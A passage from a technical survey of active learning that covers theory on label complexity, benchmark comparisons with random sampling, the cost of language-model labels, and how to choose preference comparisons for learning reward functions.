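To see why, suppose every remaining rule is wrong on at most a share r of the data. Halving r takes the labels of roughly d/r random points, as it does for a passive learner. But only a share θr of those points lie in the region of disagreement, so the active learner requests about θd labels and infers the rest. This number is the same for every halving, and reducing r to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings.

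A small θ is not guaranteed. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) were the first to analyze θ for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions about single features. They proved that the savings are large if the data have a regular, grid-like structure and no path through the tree tests the same feature twice. Without these conditions, the savings can disappear. The second condition excludes many ordinary trees, such as one that checks whether a patient is over 30 and then whether the patient is over 50.

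### Finding a good rule and knowing that it is good

Intervals are the standard example of a problem where choosing which points to label does not improve the rate at which label complexity grows. Suppose the line of 1,000 points has either a single block of 1s with 0s on both sides or no 1s at all. Each 0 rules out only blocks that include that point, so a learner cannot find the block by bisection. To be sure of finding any block of ten or more points, it has to check every tenth point, which takes 100 labels. A passive learner needs about 260 random labels for a 95% chance of hitting a block of ten. The learner that chooses needs fewer labels, but if the block is half as long, both need about twice as many, so both label complexities grow as 1/ε.

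The disagreement coefficient reflects this. If the true rule is "no 1s anywhere", then B(h, r) contains every interval of length r or less. Together these intervals cover the whole line, so the ratio is 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), by Hanneke and Yang, showed that the general condition is whether a class of rules has a finite star number. To define it, take one rule in the class and a set of points such that, for each point, another rule in the class changes the label of that point and no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. For a single boundary it is 2, because only the points immediately to the left and right of the boundary can have their labels changed individually. For intervals it is infinite, because if every point on a line is labeled 0, an interval can change any one of them to 1 and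 leave the rest at 0. If the star number is finite, label complexity grows as log(1/ε) for every distribution of the data. If it is infinite, the learner must request on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, pointed out that the argument about intervals combines two tasks, finding a rule with a low error rate and proving that its error rate is low. Passive learners usually need about the same number of labels for both, but active learners can need far fewer for the first. Their algorithm for intervals requests labels for random points until it finds a 1, then bisects on both sides to find the ends of the block. If the block covers a fifth of the line, the learner needs about five labels to find a 1 and at most 20 more to find the ends. If there are no 1s, its default answer, "no 1s", is correct before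 it requests any labels.

Finding a 1 takes about 1/w labels if the block of 1s covers a share w of the line. Only the bisection that then locates the block's ends depends on ε, so for any given block the label complexity grows as log(1/ε). But the learner has no way to tell when it has finished. If 50 labels are all 0, there may be no 1s, but a learner would also see 50 0s about 60% of the time if there were a block of ten 1s.

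Balcan and colleagues proved more generally that, for any class with a finite VC dimension and any true rule, some active learner has a label complexity that grows more slowly than 1/ε. Their method required the distribution of the data, which is rarely known in practice. Hanneke later showed how to convert any passive method into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels on every nontrivial problem, provided the labels contain no errors.

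The advantage may begin only after a number of labels that depends on the unknown rule, so someone with a fixed budget can't count on it. For any budget, a block can be so short that every labelled point misses it. Someone who has to demonstrate a low error rate gains even less. The obvious way to show with 95% confidence that a finished rule has an error rate below 1% is to test it on about 300 random points and find no mistakes. Choosing the training labels well doesn't shorten that test.

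### Labels from a pool and constructed queries

A learner with simpler rules than intervals can run into the same trouble if it can only label points from a pool. One such rule is a halfspace, which divides the data with a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, and gives each side a different label. In an example from *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026), all the points lie on a curve such as a circle, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If only one of 1,000 points has the label 1, the learner may have to label nearly all of them to find it.

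Constructed queries, which theorists call membership queries, solve this problem because the learner can request labels for positions far outside the circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the learner can query positions on a larger circle with the same centre and a radius of 1,000. The dividing line passes very close to the centre relative to the larger circle's size, so nearly half the positions on that circle have the label 1, and two opposite positions almost always have different labels. Starting from such a pair, the learner can bisect to find the two points where the line crosses the larger circle, which determine the line. The number of labels needed grows as log(1/ε).

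Wang and Dughmi show that intervals remain hard because no position outside the data makes a short interval easy to find. They conjecture that the difficulty depends on how many constructed queries it takes to halve the number of remaining rules, but nobody has yet proved a general condition like the one for pools.

Large savings can also be hard to achieve when the data don't lie on a circle. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied points from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in d dimensions, which has no empty regions. A learner with a pool of m points needs on the order of d/(ε log m) labels, compared with d/ε for a passive learner. Squaring the size of the pool only halves the number of labels needed, so a large saving requires a pool that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

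Rare labels are again the difficulty. When the number of dimensions, d, is high, the directions from the centre to any two random points are almost at right angles. If 1% of the points have the label 1, finding one of them hardly helps the learner find the next, and it has to find roughly d of them before their average gives a useful direction.

With constructed queries, Diakonikolas and colleagues need only about

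min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × (a power of log(1/ε))

labels, where p is the share of the data with the rarer label. Their algorithm runs in a reasonable time and works even if no halfspace fits all the labels, although it only guarantees an error rate within a constant multiple of the best achievable one. The first term is the cost of finding examples of the rarer label. It disappears if the learner receives a few of them at the start, as Lewis and Gale's program did with its three news titles. Without such examples, the term is hard to avoid. Asking about distant positions would find the rarer label quickly if every answer were correct, but a tiny amount of noise can make the answers out there useless.

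*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) shows that when a method for constructed queries calls for the label of a point that isn't in the pool, the learner can use the label of a pool point in almost the same direction. For Gaussian data and many other distributions, the learner then needs nearly as few labels as with constructed queries, as long as the labels are error-free. This is consistent with the result of Diakonikolas and colleagues because Sharma puts no limit on the size of the pool, and the number of unlabelled points the method inspects grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the learner has to fix a limit in advance, then in three or more dimensions there is always some distribution for which it again needs 1/ε labels. A pool can therefore replace constructed queries when the data have few dimensions, but no realistic pool is big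 enough for this method when the data have hundreds.

### When no rule is perfect

In most real problems, every rule the learner considers makes some mistakes. The learner then aims for an error rate within ε of the best achievable one, usually written ν. Theorists call this agnostic learning.

Mild noise raises label complexity, but it still grows as log(1/ε). If annotators are right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority of seven annotators is right 99.7% of the time. A learner that bisects the line of 1,000 points, using the majority label from seven annotators for each point it queries, needs 70 labels and has a 97% chance of finding the exact boundary.

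Labels that are nearly coin flips cause much more trouble. Suppose a tenth of a collection of photos are blurry, and 55% of the blurry ones have the label 1. Every rule in the class gives all the blurry photos the same label and labels the rest correctly. Predicting 1 for the blurry photos gives an error rate of 4.5% overall, and predicting 0 gives 5.5%. To have a 95% chance of choosing the better prediction, the learner needs about 270 labels for blurry photos. An active learner can request only those labels, while a passive learner needs about 2,700 random labels because only one photo in ten is blurry. If the split were 52.5% to 47.5%, both would need four times as many.

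Choosing which data to label therefore still saves 90% of the labels in this example, but the saving no longer grows with the precision required. In general, a passive learner needs about d × ν/ε² labels for small ε. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) describes a passive method that attains the best possible rate at every level of ν. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that an active learner needs at least about ν²/ε² labels when the noise is arbitrary. If ν is fixed, both quantities grow as 1/ε², which rules out an exponential saving.

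This can also happen with clear photos, if their labels follow a definite pattern that the learner's rules are too simple to express. In that case a passive learner can sometimes do better by memorising the points it has seen. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) showed in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that if any two rules disagree on only a limited number of inputs, passive label complexity grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This leaves less room for an active learner to save labels.

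Kääriäinen's result left open whether an active learner could always get close to ν²/ε². The best general methods came with a guarantee of about θ × d × ν²/ε² labels. When labels are noisy, θ counts only disagreements at distances of about ν or more, but it can still be as large as 1/ν, which turns ν² back into ν and leaves no saving over passive learning. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed θ from the leading term, the part of the bound that dominates when ε is small:

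passive learning: d × ν/ε²

active learning: d × ν²/ε²

Both expressions omit constants and the dependence on the required confidence. The active learner's term is ν times the passive learner's, so it is a twentieth as large if the best rule's error rate is 5% and a quarter as large if the rate is 25%. The saving is greatest when the best rule is nearly perfect, and it holds for every class with a finite VC dimension, including intervals.

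At ordinary levels of precision the saving can be smaller, because the learner also needs the labels it would need without noise. For intervals, the number of these labels grows as 1/ε. If ν = 5% and ε = 1%, and we ignore d and the constants, the active learner needs about 25 labels for the leading term plus 100 for the noise-free term. The passive learner needs about 500 + 100, so the overall saving is roughly fivefold. With ε = 0.1%, it rises to about fifteenfold.

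The algorithm separates the noisy part of the data from the rest. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) used a similar strategy for passive learning with labels that may be extremely noisy, but only rarely. In outline, the active learner keeps a list of rules whose estimated error rates are close to the best, and shortens it as labels come in. It then looks for two rules on the list that have nearly the same error rate but disagree on a large share of the data. One of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, and since their error rates are almost equal, each is wrong on about half of those points. The learner sets these points aside as a noisy region and repeats the search on the remaining data. When it finds no more such pairs, the rules on the list nearly agree outside the noisy region, and the learner can spend most of its labels inside it.

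The factor of ν comes from the size of the noisy region. Two rules that are each wrong on a share ν of the data can disagree on at most 2ν of it. So when ν is small, the learner sets aside few points at each step, and concentrating labels on them saves a lot of labeling.

This method can take too much computation to be practical, because the theorem covers only the number of labels, not the computing time. Comparing all pairs of rules is easy for a boundary on a line but infeasible for a neural network. Even finding a single rule with the fewest mistakes on noisy labels is NP-hard for linear classifiers, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. The theorem shows that a good decision needs fewer labels than a passive learner would use, but it doesn't give a practical way to choose them.

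Price and Zhou instead compared their algorithm with the best possible one for the particular rules and data. If any method can get its error rate down to a constant multiple of ν with m labels, theirs can do so with about m × log(number of rules) labels. For a boundary among 1,000 points, that is about ten times as many labels as the best possible method needs. They also proved that improving on this logarithmic factor is NP-hard in general.

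### Sampling bias and importance weighting

A learner that chooses its labels ends up with an unrepresentative sample. If it treats that sample as representative, it can settle on a poor rule and never find out. The theorist Sanjoy Dasgupta illustrates this with groups of points along a line. Suppose a pool of a million points has four groups:

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | Label |
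|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 47.5% | 1 |

Each of the learner's rules has a single boundary and labels everything to the left 0 and everything to the right 1. The best boundary lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies only group 3, for an error rate of 2.5%. A boundary between groups 3 and 4 misclassifies group 2, for an error rate of 5%.

The learner starts with ten random labels, and 46% of the time they all come from groups 1 and 4. It puts its boundary midway between those two groups, which we can assume is inside group 3, and requests labels for the nearest points. Their labels are 0, so it moves the boundary to the right until it reaches the gap between groups 3 and 4. From then on, every label it requests agrees with its rule, so it appears to make no mistakes. It would have to label nearly all 25,000 points in group 3 before it requested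 a label from group 2. CAL fails too, because a single 0 from group 3 permanently eliminates the best boundary.

Importance weighting corrects the learner's estimate of its error rate. For each point, the learner sets a probability p of requesting the label, which must be above zero, and then decides at random. A label that had a probability p of being requested counts 1/p times:

estimated error rate = (sum of 1/p over the requested labels that the rule gets wrong) / (number of points considered, including those skipped)

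A point with probability p = 10% of entering the sample counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts once, as it would in a random sample.

Suppose the learner considers 1,000 points from the pool and requests every label in group 3 and 10% of the labels elsewhere, for a total of about 120 labels. About 50 of the points are in group 2. The learner requests labels for five of these on average and counts each one as ten. Its estimate for the boundary between groups 3 and 4 therefore averages 5%, which is correct, and it can tell that the other boundary is better.

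Labeling fewer points makes the estimate less stable. With 50 points in group 2 and 25 in group 3, the learner will label two or fewer points from group 2 about 11% of the time. It then underestimates the errors there and picks the wrong boundary. Lowering the labeling probability from 10% to 1% would reduce the total to about 35 labels, but the learner would then get no labels from group 2 about 60% of the time. A learner has to keep labeling some points where it is already confident to protect itself against mistakes it doesn't know about.

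*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes a way to set these probabilities without keeping a version space. For each new point, the learner trains the best rule it can, then the best rule that gives this point the opposite label. If the two have similar estimated error rates, the point's label is in doubt, and the learner always requests it. The larger the difference, the less likely the learner is to request the label. This works with an ordinary training program. The weighted labels also give unbiased error estimates for types of rule that the learner never considered, so people can reuse them to evaluate a different model later. The paper proves that the method converges to the best rule in the class, assuming that the training program always finds the rule with the lowest error. With noisy data, real training programs can only approximate that rule for most kinds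 of model.

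## Whether choosing labels beats random sampling in practice

The practical case for choosing which data to label depends on four conditions. Labeling must be the main cost of building a model. The learner's scores must be reliable while it still has few labels. The chosen data must stay useful when a newer model replaces the one that chose them. And the labels saved must be worth more than the work of choosing them. Hanneke's theorem doesn't establish any of these conditions, because it is only about the number of labels.

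The price of a label varies widely. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, give a 2021 price of $6.40 for accurately outlining the contents of one image. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid about 8 cents for a crowd worker's judgement of a TikTok comment and about a tenth of a cent for a language model's. At these prices, needing 1,000 fewer labels saves $6,400 for image outlines, $83 for crowd workers' judgements and $1 for the language model's.

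### What the benchmarks find

Benchmarks of active learning have contradicted each other for years. Gonsior and colleagues reviewed earlier work in which three surveys found that uncertainty scores did best, but each recommended a different score. Two others found that other kinds of strategy did better. In a 2013 study, random sampling beat most strategies in 89% of the experiments. Another group repeated a large 2021 benchmark two years later and got substantially different results, and more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random sampling.

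To find out why, Gonsior and colleagues ran 28 implementations of selection strategies on 92 datasets, with six batch sizes from 1 to 100 and three simple types of classifier. They repeated each setup with 100 combinations of starting labels and test data. The 4,636,800 runs took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

Only the strategies that pick the point with the smallest margin did better than random sampling overall. On most datasets, the strategies differed by less than 1 percent. None did well everywhere, and even the worst ranked high on several datasets. The ranking is a little harsh on slow or faulty software, because a run that crashed or needed more than five minutes per round counted as zero. (Gonsior and colleagues chose five minutes because annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break.)

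The dataset and the batch size had large effects on the results, and large batches led to different rankings of the strategies from small ones. Averaging performance over the whole run also gave different results from looking at only one phase. The type of classifier barely changed which points the strategies picked, but it did change the rankings, which is unsurprising when the differences between strategies are so small. The starting labels and the choice of test data made little difference as long as the other settings varied.

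Results also depended on which implementation of a strategy was used. The results of two implementations of QUIRE, a strategy that looks for points that are both informative and typical, had a correlation of only 44.5%, while those of two implementations of core-set selection reached 99%. Chance explains some of the disagreement, since even two implementations of random sampling had a correlation of just 78.5%, but it doesn't explain a figure as low as QUIRE's. In one library, three different uncertainty scores gave results more similar to each other than to those of the same scores in other libraries. When a paper finds one strategy better than another, the difference may therefore come from the software rather than the strategies.

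Gonsior and colleagues also drew random subsets of their combinations to see how large a benchmark needs to be. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the rankings were so unstable that two benchmarks of the same size could easily reach opposite conclusions. With 4,000 or more, the ranking almost always came close to that of the full experiment. But when they kept the batch size or the type of classifier fixed, the ranking never matched the full experiment as well, however many combinations they drew. Their review covered 17 earlier studies, and 13 of them had used a single batch size.

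Even the advice to use margins doesn't hold for all kinds of data. *ALINC* (2026) tested strategies for classifying the nodes of a graph. Margin and entropy were the only ones that did not beat random sampling on average, though both clearly beat it on one of the four datasets. TypiClust, which labels typical points first, beat random sampling in 97.4% of comparisons.

### From accuracy to labels saved

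A difference of less than 1 percent in accuracy can correspond to a lot of labels. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% after 1,000 random labels, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Reaching 9% then takes about 1,235 random labels, so a learner that gets there with 1,000 chosen labels has saved about a fifth of them for a gain of one percentage point. When the error falls more slowly than this, each percentage point takes even more random labels.

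Studies that count labels therefore report larger effects. In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) at the US Federal Reserve trained small, fast classifiers to reproduce a large language model's judgements. One task was to sort public comments on the Federal Reserve's announcements and regulations into five groups by who wrote them. They ran the small model on the comments in random order and requested a label for each with a probability equal to the model's least-confidence score. A comment that the model classified with 70% confidence, for instance, had a 30% chance of being labelled.

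| Small model | Chosen labels needed for 90% accuracy | Random labels needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2,250 | more than 6,275 | at least 64% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1,825 | more than 6,275 | at least 71% |

A fourth type of model, a random forest, needed about as many chosen labels as random ones. But choosing labels did help when Luccioli and colleagues measured accuracy with equal weight for each of the five groups, however rare. The random forest then reached 80% with 1,200 chosen labels, but not with 6,275 random ones. Uncertain comments often come from rare groups, so choosing them gives the model more examples of those groups. With DistilBERT, a small language model, choosing labels saved only 10–20%, and that figure comes from a single run. Luccioli and colleagues may also overstate the savings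 somewhat, because they compare the methods at accuracy levels that the chosen labels could reach within the budget.

The average saving looks similar in ecology. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies, mostly of sound recordings and camera-trap photos. The mean reduction in labels was 64%, but it was calculated from only seven studies with a random baseline. Some studies report reductions of more than 99%, partly because camera traps take many nearly identical photos, so a small random sample would also have been enough. Random sampling sometimes wins. In a 2018 comparison of seven strategies on long environmental recordings, the only one that never beat the baseline was margin sampling, which won in Gonsior and colleagues' experiment.

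Without a random baseline, it's hard to tell how much choosing which data to label contributed. *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026) found that active learning did about as well as standard training with much less data, but a random sample of the same size might have done just as well.

Most of these comparisons also leave out the random sample that a project needs for testing. Suppose choosing which data to label cuts the training labels from 1,000 to 360, a 64% reduction. If the project needs 300 random labels for testing either way, the total falls from 1,300 to 660, a 49% reduction. McEwen and colleagues found that ecology studies almost never count test labels.

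The largest savings are in training interatomic potentials, models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them. Each label is a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, surveyed more than 70 studies and found that models built for one system often needed a tenth as many calculations. They add that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random baseline. In many of these studies, the model runs a simulation and a new calculation is made whenever its uncertainty is high, so there is no fixed pool to sample from at random.

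*Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) compared active learning with random sampling from a fixed pool on three datasets of chemical reactions. The learner began with 50 labelled structures and added 150 in each of 20 rounds. Choosing structures whose representations in a pretrained network differed from each other beat random sampling on all three datasets, for both energies and forces. Choosing by committee disagreement gave mixed results. The gains were larger on a measure that gives extra weight to big errors than on the plain average error, so the chosen data seem to have helped most with cases the model got badly wrong.

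### Whether the scores work early on

One experiment shows how misleading early choices can be. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation*, Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how blood moves through a branching artery. Each label came from a fluid simulation that took about 15 minutes. The learner started with two random arteries and roughly doubled its training set each round until it had 128.

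With 4, 8, 16 and 32 training arteries, random selection did best. With 64 and 128, all three selection strategies produced smaller average errors. An unreliable model can't fully explain the strategies' poor start, because one of them didn't use the model. It picked the arteries whose shapes differed most from those already in the training set, and its early results fit the argument that a learner with few labels should begin with typical examples. Even with 128 training arteries, random selection did slightly better on the easiest 20–40% of arteries, while the selection strategies did better on the difficult ones.

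The best strategy in this experiment requested simulations for the arteries whose predicted flows most violated the equations of fluid dynamics, regardless of how confident the model was. With 64 arteries, it did about as well as the other strategies did with 128. This approach requires known laws that a correct answer must obey. Without them, the learner usually has to rely on the model's own uncertainty, and Chepkasov and colleagues report that for interatomic potentials this is often least reliable where it matters most. In several recent comparisons, disagreement among a committee of models was only weakly related to the actual error.

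Active learning is easier to start with a pretrained model, because the model already places similar inputs close together. McEwen and colleagues suggest that a project can skip the initial random sample if a pretrained model covers the species of interest.

### Whether chosen data help the next model

In his 2009 survey, Settles warned that a training set chosen by one model is a biased sample suited to that model, and might be less useful to a different kind of model. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) calls this the "test of time" problem. It matters because labels are expensive and people often keep them longer than any particular model.

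In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) compared actively chosen data with random samples, including when one model chose the data and another was trained on them. They tested a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network on four text classification datasets, with two label budgets. Training a model on data it had chosen itself beat random sampling in 17 of 24 cases. Training it on data that a different model had chosen beat random sampling in only 20 of 48 cases and did worse in 27.

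The differences were small, as in Gonsior and colleagues' benchmark. On one dataset, for example, an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word) was 86.7% accurate when trained on randomly chosen data, 87.6% on data it had chosen itself and 85.8% on data chosen by the other neural network. Lowell and colleagues got better results on a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. There, data chosen by the other model beat randomly chosen data in seven of eight cases and tied in the eighth.

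Later work on pretrained language models is more encouraging. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) trained one model on data chosen using another, with three models of similar design: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Of 72 such transfers, 40 beat random sampling, 15 made no significant difference and 17 did worse. With the first 500 labels excluded from the comparison, 56 did better and 5 did worse. People rarely stop labelling that early, so the second figures are more relevant to most projects.

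The selection strategy mattered more than the pair of models. With BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, 20 of 24 transfers succeeded, while entropy had 10 successes and 11 failures. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the models learn roughly the same boundary between the labels but have the most difficulty with different parts of it. BADGE spreads its queries along the whole boundary, so it selects similar examples for different models. Entropy concentrates on one part at a time, and that part differs between models until there are enough labels to cover the boundary. By the end of the experiment, the difference between the two strategies had disappeared.

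A larger model may even select better data for a smaller model than the smaller model would. In *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B learned more from examples selected by Llama3-8B than from its own selections, especially when only an eighth of the dataset was kept. The risk that Settles described therefore seems real but modest when the old and new models are similar. The risk is harder to judge for a kind of model that nobody has built yet. McEwen and colleagues recommend that people at least record how they selected a dataset, so that later users can allow for the bias.

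### What choosing costs

Choosing takes computing time, because the model usually has to be retrained before each round. In the blood-flow experiment, training one network took about two hours. Reaching 64 arteries meant training five networks to choose what to simulate next, which took about ten hours. This approach needed 64 fewer simulations than random selection, which saved about 16 hours, a modest gain after ten hours of training. But Rygiel and colleagues note that simulating a real patient's artery can take several hours. At three hours each, avoiding 64 simulations would save 192 hours for the same ten hours of training.

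Smaller batches use more up-to-date scores but require more retraining. *nnActive* (2025), a benchmark on 3D medical images, found that halving the batch size roughly doubles the computation, with diminishing returns. Scoring a large pool also takes time. Luccioli and colleagues' method avoids most of this scoring because it processes comments one by one. The support vector machine accepted 18% of the comments it scored, so it needed to score only about 137 to fill a batch of 25, instead of all 125,179.

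Annotators' time can be a bigger problem. A clear bird call takes seconds to confirm, but a faint or ambiguous one may need long analysis, and selecting by uncertainty favours the ambiguous ones. If a chosen recording takes twice as long to label as a random one, halving the number of labels saves no time. Most studies don't measure this because they simulate the annotator by looking up existing labels.

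Setting up an active learning system also takes work, and teams can't know in advance whether it will be worth the effort, because finding out which strategy suits their data would require the labels they hoped to avoid paying for. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work with language data, found that complicated setup, uncertain savings and poor tools still discouraged them from using active learning, as a similar survey had found more than 15 years earlier.

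### Google's ads experiment

One of the largest reductions in training data comes from Google. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, fine-tuned models to recognise ads that break the company's policies, such as clickbait. They chose the ads for experts to label in four steps:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or harmless.
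2. A program sorts the ads with each label into clusters and looks for places where clickbait clusters overlap with harmless ones.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs, starting with those that represent the largest part of the collection if there are too many.

Krause and Chang used about half of the expert labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The improved model then labelled the ads again, and the process was repeated five or six times. They compared the resulting models with models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

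| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled training ads | 400–450 | about 250 |
| Larger model, crowdsourced labels | .36 | .23 |
| Larger model, chosen ads with expert labels | .56 | .38 |
| Smaller model, crowdsourced labels | .24 | .13 |
| Smaller model, chosen ads with expert labels | .25 | .13 |
| Crowd workers themselves | .59 | .41 |
| Experts with each other | .81 | .78 |

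The larger model (3.25 billion parameters) improved a lot. The smaller one (1.8 billion) hardly improved, but it matched its earlier performance with a tiny fraction of the data. Both were small by current standards. Even after improving, the larger model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the ads well, because the labels also got better. Crowd workers often disagreed with the experts, especially on the harder task, so a model trained on their labels learned many of their mistakes. Krause and Chang say their method reliably beats crowdsourced data only if agreement among the experts is above about .8. The share of positive examples also rose, from about 5% to about 40%. The test ads came from the same selection process as the training ads, which may have favoured the models trained on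 chosen ads.

To isolate the effect of selection, Google would have needed the same experts to label randomly chosen ads for comparison. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so a purely random sample of 400 would contain at most a handful. But the experts could have labelled random samples of the ads the language model had called clickbait and of those it had called harmless, in proportions that gave the same final balance. If a model trained on those labels had done equally well, the search for similar pairs would have been unnecessary.

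### When a language model supplies the labels

Cheap machine labels weaken the premise that labels are the main cost. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) estimated that a ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a twentieth as much as a crowd worker's. Choosing which comments to label saved Luccioli and colleagues 1,200 labels for their support vector machine. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid to label TikTok comments, those labels would cost about $1.30. Public comments are probably longer than TikTok comments, but even at ten times the price the saving would be about $13. Labelling all 125,179 comments at the lower price would cost about $135.

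Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, and compared choosing which comments to label with labelling everything. A language model first filtered about 278,000 comments down to 25,974 that mentioned immigration. They then trained classifiers on labels for up to 530 chosen comments, on labels for the same number of random comments, on 3,800 human labels, and on GPT-5.2's labels for almost the whole pool.

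The machine labels for the whole pool cost $28 and produced a better classifier than the 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. Even the 530 chosen human labels cost more, at $44. None of the four selection strategies tested (entropy, BALD, core-set and BADGE) reliably beat random sampling, whether people or a language model supplied the labels. The filtering may be part of the reason. Active learning often helps by finding rare examples, but a cheap model had already done much of that selection for about $6, leaving a pool in which more than a fifth of the comments were hostile according to GPT-5.2.

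Cheap labels don't help if they are consistently wrong, because a classifier trained on more of them learns the mistake more thoroughly. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) found that labels from language models often aren't good enough for real applications, but that combining the labels of several models came close to human annotation. The wording of the request also matters. Hakimi and colleagues got their good result by asking GPT-5.2 two questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. When they asked a single overall question instead, the same model marked 7,847 comments as hostile, compared with 5,651 with the two questions. They needed 1,200 comments that several people had labelled to tell which wording was better, because more machine labels could not have shown this.

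## Choosing which question to ask a person

A language model can label a comment for a tenth of a cent, but no pool of labels shows how fast a particular person wants a robot to move around their kitchen. The learner has to ask them, and people soon tire of answering. In most methods, the person compares two options, such as two routes a robot could take or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one.

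### From comparisons to a reward function

To learn from these answers, the learner needs a reward function with adjustable parts. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe each trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) by a few numbers called features, such as speed or distance from obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

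The learner starts with a belief about the weights and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to update it after each answer, as in the example of the person walking round the rug.

For complicated behaviour, nobody can list the right features in advance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a neural network instead. It assigns a reward to each moment of a short video clip and adds these up to score the clip. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising

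loss = −(sum over comparisons of log P(the clip the person chose))

They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If one clip's reward is 6 higher than the other's, the plain formula gives a 0.25% chance that someone picks the worse clip, so a single accidental answer would distort the rewards a lot. Allowing for random answers raises that chance to about 5%.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. At that speed, the 700 comparisons that were enough for a range of simulated robot tasks take between 35 minutes and an hour. That is a long time to answer questions, so it matters which pairs a person sees.

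### Volume removal and information gain

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues chose comparisons by volume removal, asking the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. In a driving simulation, this method found the right reward function faster than methods without active question selection.

Because people make mistakes, an answer rarely eliminates a hypothesis completely. Instead, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the answer, and the volume removed is the total weight that disappears. If the weights add up to 1 at the start and p is the learner's overall probability that the person will pick the first option, then

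expected volume removed = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical options reach this maximum. Every hypothesis gives each option a 50% chance, so either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

Nearly identical options have almost the same problem. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot's owner could want any speed from 0 to 10 m/s, and volume removal leads the robot to ask whether they would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. If we assume that each metre per second away from the owner's ideal speed costs 1 unit of reward, we can compare several questions:

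| Speeds to choose between (m/s) | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.500 | 0.76 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.495 | 0.73 |

Volume removal gives the same score to the first three questions and a slightly lower one to the fourth, the choice between 2 and 7, which is nearly the best of the four. The fourth scores lower only because the learner predicts that 55% of people will pick 7. A question with two identical options always splits people exactly in half, which few useful questions do.

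Information gain, calculated as in BALD, avoids this by subtracting the person's uncertainty about the answer from the learner's. For 4.9 and 5.1, the learner's uncertainty is 1 bit, but the person's is 0.993 bits, because someone with a clear ideal speed would still pick the worse option about 45% of the time. For 2 and 8, the person's uncertainty is only 0.24 bits. The best questions are therefore ones that the person finds easy but whose answers the learner can't predict. Calculating information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

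Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal gave good results, despite being badly flawed, because the search for the best question was imperfect. The search usually stopped at a question that was better than its neighbours, and that question was often more informative than the true optimum.

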